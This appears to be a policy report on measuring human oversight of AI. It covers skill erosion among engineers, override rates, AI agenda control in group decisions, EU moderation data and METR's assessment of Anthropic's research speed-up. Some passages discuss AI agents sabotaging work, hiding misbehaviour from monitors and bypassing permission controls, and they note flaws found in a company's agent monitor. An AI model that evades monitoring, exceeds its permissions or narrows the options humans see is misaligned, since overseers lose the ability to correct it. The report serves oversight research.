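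Chan and colleagues recommend recording how severe each incident was, how the company detected it, and whether the AI system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. If people increasingly discover incidents by chance, the monitoring is probably missing many others. Trials with deliberate sabotage can help estimate the share of incidents that monitoring detects. But an AI system told to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that hides its behaviour unprompted, so the true number of incidents could be much higher than estimated. Outside evaluators have also begun to test the systems that AI companies use to monitor their agents.

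Building and running the monitoring takes most of the engineering time and computing power. Firms that only use AI have simpler records but face the same ambiguity. For example, if a bank makes it easier to report a wrongly blocked payment, complaints will rise even if its AI system makes no more mistakes than before.

### Whether people are losing the skills to check AI

A team's current catch rate does not show whether its members are keeping the skills they will need later. The best experimental evidence on how AI affects those skills comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which reports randomised experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library.

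According to Anthropic's account of the research, 52 mostly junior engineers built two features with Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once. Some had an AI assistant and the others coded by hand. They all then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test a skill people need to check AI's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

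Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The 12 who relied on it heavily to write or debug their code averaged less than 40%. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had it write code and then asked questions about that code averaged 86%. Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, objects that the scores for such small groups are statistically meaningless. It also points out that the quiz left out code writing, where AI helps most, and measured only what people had absorbed from a 35-minute tutorial.

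The objection about small groups is fair, and Anthropic does not claim that these ways of using AI caused the scores. Omitting code writing matters less here, because overseeing AI depends more on reading and debugging code than on writing it. The short task is the more serious limitation. The experiment shows people failing to learn a new skill rather than losing one they already had.

Evidence that experienced people lose skills comes mainly from their own reports. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asked AI how to use it, and so lacked expertise in it. Another said "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer",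 but thought the skills could return if needed. A third objected that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will someday go back to how it was. People may not need to write code as fluently as before, but they will still need to recognise when AI's code is wrong. The survey was not anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

In a survey reported in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents identified skill degradation as a challenge, and the same share identified reduced understanding of generated code. Yet 89.8% said they always or often verified AI's code. One interviewee who had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology could check the project's behavior but not its code.

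Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They also reported stepping through code with a debugger less often, but finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. This could mean that their skills are intact or that AI now finds more of the bugs.

A company could test whether its engineers can still catch faults by giving the same people a debugging exercise without AI every six months, and recording how many faults they find and how long they take. The exercises would have to be equally difficult, and each would take an hour or two per person. The TSA already tests its airport screeners' proficiency every year, and it retrains those who have been away from screening, with the amount of training depending on how long they were absent. An engineer who has written no code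 for five months may need a similar check.

If engineers' unaided scores fall while their catch rate on planted faults stays the same, they are probably relying more on AI tools to find the faults. The company should then plant faults that those tools are known to miss and see whether anyone still finds them.

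## Measuring decisions made by AI in firms and governments

Outside software, much of the work people hand to AI is making decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to interview or whether to take down a post. The best-known figures on AI in ordinary organisations come from surveys of adoption. In the United States, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and the pollster Gallup asks employees how often they use it at work. The consultancy McKinsey asks companies how widely they use AI and whether it has affected their profits.

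These surveys track the spread of AI, but they provide little information about who makes decisions. Suppose one lender's staff use a chatbot to tidy up letters to customers, while another lender lets an AI system reject loan applications without human review. Both count as adopters. If the first lender later lets AI reject applications too, the adoption figure stays the same because that lender was already counted. How often employees use AI is no better a guide, since a daily user may question everything it produces and a weekly user may approve 500 of its decisions in an afternoon.

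### Four measures of who decides

Four measurements get closer to the question:

- the share of decisions that take effect without a person
- the override rate, which is how often a person changes a decision that an AI system proposed
- the time a person spends on each decision
- whether the organisation could still decide without the AI.

*Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, recommends tracking trends in override rates and decision times, along with the scope of an AI system's authority. Benjamin Boudreaux, the policy researcher interviewed, argues that each handover to AI may make perfect sense, but that thousands of them together leave no human really deciding anything.

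The override rate can mislead when people track it alone. In this made-up example, a benefits office changes which claims its staff see.

| Claims per month | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI decides alone | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Staff decide after an AI recommendation | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommendations that staff change | 120 | 100 |
| Share of decisions without a person | 60% | 90% |
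| Override rate | 3% | 10% |

The office's override rate has more than tripled because AI now settles the 3,000 simplest claims without staff review. Staff see a quarter as many claims as before and make fewer corrections in total, so the higher rate does not show that they are scrutinising the AI more closely. If the AI makes the same mistakes as in January, about 20 errors that staff would have corrected now go through every month. An office that reports an override rate should therefore also report how many decisions staff saw.

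As with code review, the most useful figure for decision times is the share of cases that staff closed faster than anyone could read them. A claim file of 2,000 words takes about eight minutes to read. If staff confirm half of the AI's recommendations in under a minute each, they have not read those files. They may have read a summary that the AI wrote, in which case the AI also chose which facts they saw.

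### A low override rate in Poland

A low override rate is hard to interpret, as a profiling system in Poland shows. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could get. Clerks could change the computer's result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

A low override rate could mean that the computer usually chose a sensible profile and the clerks agreed with it. It could also mean that they deferred to it, perhaps because they had little time or because changing a result was more trouble than accepting it. Suppose clerks correct 5 results in every 1,000. That is nearly all of the computer's mistakes if it put 6 people in the wrong profile, but only one in twenty if it put 100 people in the wrong profile. A clerk who enters the answers can also influence the profile before the computer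 calculates it, which would not show up in an override count.

An office can tell which reading is right by giving a random sample of cases to clerks who do not see the computer's result. Suppose they choose a different profile from the computer in 30 of 200 cases, or 15%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is far more often than clerks override the computer, but it does not prove deference, because clerks also disagree with one another. The office should therefore have two clerks judge each case independently. If they differ from each other in 14% of cases, the computer differs from a clerk about as often as another clerk does. If they differ in only 4%, clerks are probably accepting many results they would not have chosen themselves.

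This comparison doesn't show which profile was correct, since the clerks may share a prejudice that the computer lacks. But it is less risky than planting wrong recommendations to test whether clerks notice them, because an error they missed could deprive someone of training or benefits.

### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

Override rates are designed for cases where one person has the last word on a recommendation, but groups make many important decisions, and AI can change how much power each member has. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) analyses this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a decision if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any member would end that power. The paper proposes tracking how decisive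 coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

People can lose agency, the capacity to shape what happens, in three ways. In disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in the decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides. In agenda control, AI influences which options reach the people who decide.

An invented panel of five people, who choose a supplier by majority vote, shows how each route affects the measures.

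| Arrangement | Needed to win | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions of people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people vote | 3 votes | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Two of them leave | 2 votes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Two AI systems join the original five | 4 votes | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| AI draws up the shortlist, counting only the final vote | 3 votes | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| AI draws up the shortlist, counting the whole process | A place on the shortlist and 3 votes | 10 | 4 | 0 |

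After two people leave, decisions that used to take three people take only two. Measuring the size of the minimal coalitions detects this change. Measuring only their composition would not, because every remaining coalition still consists of people.

When two AI systems join a five-person committee that decides by majority, people hold five of the seven votes, but only 5 of the 35 possible four-vote majorities contain no AI. To win without AI support, people now need four of the five human votes instead of three. Their position is weaker still if both systems run on the same model and always vote together, because the systems then need only two people on their side. Whoever calculates the measure should therefore treat copies of a model as a bloc.

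An AI system with agenda control decides which options people vote on but does not take part in the vote. Suppose all five people on the panel would have preferred supplier A, but the AI system's shortlist contains only B and C. The panel chooses B by four votes to one. The minutes record a decision by five people, with no AI vote and no override, because there was no recommendation to reject. If the AI had paired B with a supplier that nobody wanted, it would in effect have chosen the winner. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

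The loss of human oversight appears only if the count includes the AI's shortlisting as well as the vote. A supplier needs the AI to list it and three people to vote for it, so the AI belongs to every minimal coalition and can veto any supplier. Organisations therefore have to record who drew up the options as well as who chose among them.

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion of agency ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A firm whose owner decides everything also fits this description, so an indicator needs to record who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many there are. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never regain control if the coalition consists of AI systems. The systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decision processes would be costly and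 complex.

The model is limited as an indicator because coalitions describe who has the power to settle a decision, and people may not use the power they have. A panel member who always copies the AI's recommendation still counts as a person, as would a Polish clerk who never changed a profile. Most organisations also decide through sign-offs and informal agreement instead of votes, so two analysts could reconstruct different coalitions from the same rules. Coalition counts are therefore best used alongside override rates and blind comparisons.

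### Checking what the AI left out

An organisation can test for agenda control by checking what the AI rejected. For example, suppose a firm's AI system shortlists 50 of 1,000 job applicants each month. A colleague draws 100 of the 950 rejected applications at random, mixes them with some from the shortlist, and asks recruiters which they would have shortlisted, without telling them what the AI decided. If the recruiters pick four of the 100 rejected applications, the AI is probably turning away about 38 people a month whom a recruiter would have wanted to consider. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 10 to more than 90, so the firm should pool several months of results before comparing periods.

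Reviewing rejected options requires a record of them. When an AI system generates the options itself, such as a list of possible budget cuts, there is no record of the ones it didn't generate. People can instead write down their own options before they see the AI's. Boudreaux does this when using AI, out of concern about accepting whatever the model offers. A management team could do it for one decision in five and record how often the option it chose was on its own list. If that share fell from 70% to 20%, the AI might be proposing better ideas, or the managers might have stopped putting effort into their own lists. An outsider who rated both lists without knowing which was the AI's could help determine which explanation was right.

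### Testing whether people could take decisions back

Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations and governments to monitor the human membership of decisive coalitions over time because, as in the gradual disempowerment argument, no single change is likely to look catastrophic. They suggest that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military uses of AI and critical infrastructure. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

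Their other main recommendation is to test reversibility, meaning whether an organisation could return decisions to humans if it had to. Returning them requires people with the right expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and procedures for deliberating together.

The benefits office could begin by calculating the share of claims its caseworkers could decide without AI. If each claim takes 30 minutes without AI, 10,000 claims a month would take 5,000 hours. Twelve caseworkers with 120 hours each a month can supply 1,440 hours, enough for 2,880 claims, or 29% of the total. If four caseworkers leave and the office does not replace them, that share falls to 19%. The office's ordinary performance figures would not show this change, because the AI would keep deciding claims at the same speed.

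The 30-minute figure should come from a drill. Once a quarter, the office could switch off the AI for a day, have staff decide a random set of claims, and compare their decisions with those of an experienced panel. The drill would also expose problems that a calculation would miss. For example, it may turn out that only the AI system can search the scanned documents. An office may not need to decide every claim by hand, but it should know whether it could handle the urgent ones, and for how long.

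### The EU's record of moderation decisions

Few organisations publish data on individual decisions, but the European Union requires online platforms to do so. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons and file a copy in a public database. Each statement records whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated.

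On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed that 367 platforms had submitted 3.8 billion statements about their decisions over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The platforms had marked 43% of these decisions as fully automated.

The trend in the automated share is much less clear than its size. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) found that automation enforced the vast majority of decisions in 439 million statements that eight large platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. *50 million times right*, an article on the German technology news site heise online about the Commission's two-year review of the law, reports that platforms were making half of their moderation decisions without human control by early 2026. The European Commission put the fully automated share at 42% on 23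 August, ten days before the 43% figure. After rounding, a rise from 42.4% to 42.6% would be enough to produce that difference.

The total share of automated decisions depends partly on the mix of platforms, so its fall since early 2026 does not show that people have taken decisions back. Suppose a marketplace automates 30% of its decisions and files 400 million statements, and a social network automates 90% and files 200 million. Together they automate 50%. If the marketplace's volume doubles, the combined share falls to 42%, although neither platform automates a smaller share of its own decisions.

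Maynard reports in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements of reasons under the EU's Digital Services Act, nearly all of them about product listings. The size of that majority is uncertain, because Maynard's total of a couple of billion statements a month is about three times what the Commission's count implies. A figure pooled across platforms may still mostly describe one company's shopping listings. It is therefore better to look for trends one platform at a time, using the monthly counts in Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, which are available from September 2023 onwards.

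### Faults in the EU data

Following one platform does not help if it mislabels its decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the half-yearly reports of eight social media platforms with 630 million statements that the same platforms filed for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | How it labels its decisions in the database | Evidence against the label |
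|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | None fully automated | Their own reports describe extensive automated moderation |
| X | Nearly all manual | It decided almost all cases on the day the content appeared |
| Pinterest | 99% partly automated | Its own report gives a very high share of fully automated decisions |
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | Its own report gives a fairly similar share |

X's speed is evidence against its "manual" label, because Papaevangelou and Votta found that manual decisions generally take longer than automated ones. For the other platforms, the conflict may come partly from different definitions of "fully automated". A change in labelling could easily outweigh a change in practice. Facebook and Instagram filed about 237 million of the 630 million statements. If their owner, Meta, relabelled half of these as fully automated, the automated share across the eight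 platforms would rise by 19 percentage points.

Many decisions never reach the database. YouTube reported 30 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, excluding advertisements, but the database contains only 170,000. Snapchat reported 20 million against 690,000 in the database, and LinkedIn 4 million against 150,000. Other decisions arrive late. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and half of its statements came more than 30 days after the decision. A quarterly indicator calculated on the last day of the quarter would therefore miss many of X's decisions from the most recent month.

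Errors that are rare in a dataset can still distort an analysis of part of it. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found more than 12,000 erroneous records from TikTok on a single day in May 2024. They made up only about 0.1% of TikTok's records that day, but they could be common in a filtered subset of the data.

The DSA also produces something similar to an override rate, because users can complain about a decision after it takes effect. heise online reports that users have complained in 165 million cases and that platforms reversed their decision in about 30% of them. That percentage can't be applied to all moderation decisions, since people are more likely to contest the ones that look mistaken. But the measure has an advantage over an ordinary override rate, because the people who prompt the review are those affected by the decision, and they have a strong reason to examine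 it. A bank could similarly track how many applicants object when its AI system refuses them a loan, and how many of those refusals it reverses.

### Government inventories of AI

Some governments publish lists of the AI systems they use. US federal agencies, for example, compile inventories that describe each use and its purpose. These inventories count systems rather than decisions, so a chatbot that helps staff write emails and a system that ranks thousands of benefit claims each appear as one entry. A list may also grow simply because agencies have become better at reporting.

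The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers how a tool fits into a decision, how often officials use it and what people review. These descriptions could become an indicator if each record also gave the number of decisions per month, the share that took effect without a person's involvement and the share that people overrode. Until then, the records are mainly useful for choosing which systems to examine.

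### High-stakes decisions and permissions at AI companies

Some of the most important decisions at an AI company are also among the rarest, such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model. An automated share means little when there are only a dozen decisions in a quarter. Chan and colleagues instead propose a survey of the people involved in each one, who would tick every statement that applied:

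- AI generated the initial options that people chose from
- AI supplied analysis that informed the decision
- AI drafted the memo or other documents
- people adopted AI's recommendations without significant changes
- AI raised a risk or concern that changed the decision.

Respondents would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how people oversaw it. The statement about initial options is especially valuable because it directly addresses agenda control. If staff ticked it for two of twelve decisions in one quarter and nine of twelve in the next, the company would know that AI was increasingly setting the options, even though an executive still signed every approval.

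The answers depend on people's judgement, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations. A company can check some answers against the edit history of the decision memo, which shows whether an AI system wrote the first list of options. The survey does not measure whether the decisions were good, so the company should record how each one turned out six months later.

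A company can keep a permission list that states which approval is needed for each more frequent action, such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models or opening sensitive data. Chan and colleagues caution that managers may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without looking at them, so the company should compare the list with its logs, as in this made-up example.

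| Action | Rule in March | Rule in June | Times agents did it in June | Times without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change production code | A person approves | An AI reviewer approves | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Start a small training run | No approval | No approval | 300 | 300 |
| Start a large training run | A person approves | A person approves | 5 | 0 |
| Open sensitive data | A person approves | A person approves | 40 | 6 |

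Only one of the four rules changed between March and June, but that change removed human approval from 1,200 actions a month. Whether this is a problem depends partly on how reliable the agents and the AI reviewer are, which a permission list does not record. Agents also opened sensitive data without approval six times. The rules did not allow this, so the company should find out whether someone granted an exception or the agents got around the control.

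## Getting the data: who holds it and what they disclose

For most oversight indicators, the organisation that does the work holds the data, and outsiders see only what it chooses to release or is legally required to file. For example, a regulator, investor or customer usually can't check a company's permission list against its logs, because the company publishes neither.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | Public so far | Possible updates | Main obstacles |
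|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of code | The company | Occasional announcements | Weekly | Code with no recorded author |
| AI's role in each research task | The company | One round of ratings from Anthropic | Quarterly | Trade secrets; needs a task list and raters |
| Agent hours and spending | The company and its AI supplier | Some 2026 figures from OpenAI | Daily | Trade secrets |
| Division of computing power | The developer and its cloud provider | A few weeks' figures | Daily | Trade secrets |
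| Review coverage and depth | The company | Open-source projects only | Weekly | Trade secrets; staff privacy |
| Interventions in agents' work | The company and its AI supplier | Occasional averages | Weekly | Staff privacy |
| Reviewers' catch rate on planted faults | Nobody, until someone runs a test | None known | Quarterly | Missing instrumentation |
| Faults traced back to their review | The company, in scattered records | None known | Quarterly | Missing instrumentation |
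| Comprehension audits | Nobody yet | None | Quarterly | Auditors need to see trade secrets |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | The people who took part | None known | Quarterly | Trade secrets; nobody writes it down |
| Attempts by AI to subvert work | The developer | Selected incidents | Monthly | Incomplete monitoring; reputation |
| Overrides and time per decision | The firm or agency | Rarely | Monthly | Missing instrumentation; privacy |
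| Automated share of moderation decisions | Platforms and the European Commission | Yes, in the EU | Daily | Mislabelled and late records |

Trade secrets and privacy keep data from outsiders, but without instrumentation the company has no data either. Missing instrumentation is the main obstacle for the measures closest to oversight itself, such as catch rates. Most companies could not report those figures even if a law required them to.

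Privacy is easier to deal with. Review depth for a team of three reveals a lot about each member, so a company can limit published figures to groups of ten or more. A firm that rents its agents may find that only the supplier's logs record interventions. The best time to ask for those logs is before signing the contract.

### What companies volunteer

Most published figures on AI's role inside AI companies come from the companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both released internal measurements in September 2026, but these can't be combined into one series because Anthropic rated types of tasks by how much of the work AI did, while OpenAI counted agents' running time and tokens. Neither company named a level at which it would slow down or add reviewers.

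Definitions can vary even within one document. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Elsewhere, it reports that the typical engineer's daily code output has increased eightfold since 2024. Anyone updating the figure next year would have to choose between the two baselines.

Companies also have reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to let outside evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions.

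### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evaluator METR had unusually close access to a developer for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 employees, according to a news site's summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

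Anthropic also gave METR training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received the unreleased models to run its own tests.

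Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of improvement since October 2025 (earlier speed = 1) |
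|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how to treat task difficulty, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

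According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another described trying far more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to implement. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

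In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how it could be compatible with a doubling of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because new ideas get harder to find. The model is very simple, but the argument is a reason not to dismiss every high staff estimate as exaggeration.

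### The public and the private wording

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

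The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company disclosed some doubt. Benzinga reported at the time that Anthropic had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. But a reader could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97.

The difference matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra summarises it, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

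"A factor of two" can also refer to different comparisons. METR's estimate compares the current rate of progress with an earlier rate, while Anthropic's, as Benzinga describes it, compares the pace of work with what it would be without AI. Suppose the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. Progress would then be twice as fast as before, even though AI had not doubled it. A company that reports a speed-up every quarter should state the comparison each time.

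### What METR could not show

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

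The redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

METR was also going to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. This is a bigger loss for monitoring than it may seem, because Anthropic had called computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. The company had published a week of data on this split in September, but METR's assessment did not verify it.

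The assessment is mostly about the pace of AI development, so it helps estimate how much oversight Anthropic needs, not how much it gets. A faster pace also makes a fixed reporting schedule less adequate. If models improve 1.9 times as fast, a company that measures every thirteen weeks would have to measure about every seven weeks to keep the same amount of progress between measurements.

### Terms for outside assessors

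What outsiders can report depends on their contract with the developer. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

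For the November assessment, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. This right places little burden on the company and helps readers, who otherwise cannot tell a complete report from one missing its main evidence. OpenAI has since changed its approach too. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays.

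An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill is not fully independent, even if it takes no money. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. One partial remedy would be a contract that guarantees the same access for several quarters, so that a critical report in the first quarter could not end the series.

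Inside access has also produced evidence about oversight itself. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood up to 21 July 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production, but that METR has not verified this. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share evidence on their internal incidents, on whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and on how much AI speeds up research. These kinds of evidence cover automated monitoring better than staff understanding, so an organisation that hires an assessor should add comprehension audits to the contract.

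Staff time may limit how often anyone can do this. Eleven weeks with two and a half people is about 27 person-weeks, and a team that repeated the whole exercise every quarter would have two weeks between rounds. A team reporting quarterly would have to update only a short, fixed list of figures and do the full investigation once a year.

### What outsiders can piece together

Public code repositories are the best source that doesn't require a company's permission. Bodkin and colleagues used them to measure review coverage and depth in open-source AI projects, and anyone could repeat the study each quarter. But AI companies keep their most important code private, and they may review it more or less carefully than the code they publish.

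Chan and colleagues recommend public estimates of headcount and computing power. Job postings could supplement these by showing whether a company is hiring more people to review and test AI systems. Postings are weak evidence on their own, because a single one can lead to ten hires or to none.

Public information about models can lag well behind what is happening inside a company. The Institute for Progress, a US policy research organisation, notes that as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration, while Anthropic's own benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a new, faster trend. Unreleased models explain part of METR's higher estimate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump, but that the internal models make this hard to believe.

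Regulatory filings sometimes contain information that companies have not announced elsewhere. In early November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it stated in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it had already met the threshold. Such filings are worth checking because investors can sue over misleading ones, though companies write them to describe risks to shareholders, not to track oversight.

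Court cases can reveal internal emails and logs, but usually long after the events and only on the matters in dispute. A legislature can act faster. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants Congress to obtain METR's full report. A subpoena could recover the redacted evidence once, but it would not create a regular series of data.

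### What the law requires

US state laws on frontier AI deal mainly with catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. This requirement does not address people who gradually stop exercising oversight, so a company could comply even if its engineers approved every change without reading it.

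SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Companies could include review coverage, catch rates or other measures of human oversight in these summaries, but the law does not require it. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

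New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires AI developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of these is a recurring measure of oversight, though auditors could ask for one.

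Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. High-risk systems include many that sort job applicants, assess people's credit or decide on benefits. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep any system logs they control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

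The Act requires human oversight but doesn't require any measure of whether it works. A bank could train its credit officers, give them the power to overrule the system and keep all the logs without ever calculating how often they use that power. The logs would let it do so, but a bank that deletes them after six months should first calculate its override rate and decision times so that it can compare them with next year's. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring an indicator, because platforms have to label each moderation decision by how far they automated it.

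### Confidential reports and industry totals

Chan and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive metrics only with auditors or key officials. They also suggest that governments collect some of these metrics confidentially, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals. Their candidates for confidential treatment include how companies divide their computing power, the figure that Anthropic withdrew from METR's assessment. IFP favors more openness. It recommends that companies publish information on trends and risks in automated AI research, and that Congress legislate for transparency about how they manage those risks. It also recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, at least $84 million a year. CSET also wants better access to indicators.

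Confidential reporting would probably produce more candid figures, as the two versions of Anthropic's risk report suggest, but the public would then depend on officials as much as it now depends on METR. The agency receiving the reports should therefore be free to say whether a company's public claims match its confidential ones, without revealing the numbers. In August, such a statement would have been enough to warn readers that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant a factor very close to 2.

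Industry averages protect companies' confidentiality less than they appear to, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose four companies report the share of high-stakes decisions for which AI drew up the initial options, and the answers are 20%, 25%, 30% and 85%. The published average of 40% would hide the company that most needs attention, yet the company at 20% could use it to work out that its rivals average about 47%. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would reveal the problem, though people in the industry might guess whose it was.

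The burden on companies depends on the metric. If five people answer a ten-minute survey about each of a dozen major decisions, the company spends ten hours of staff time a quarter. Tracing faults back to their review takes far more work, so it is a poor first requirement.

IFP also wants policies that do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, but a badly designed reporting rule could penalize them. A company that monitors its agents closely will report more incidents than a careless rival whose agents behave just as badly. Regulators should collect each company's incident count along with the share of agent activity it monitors, and avoid ranking companies by incident count alone.

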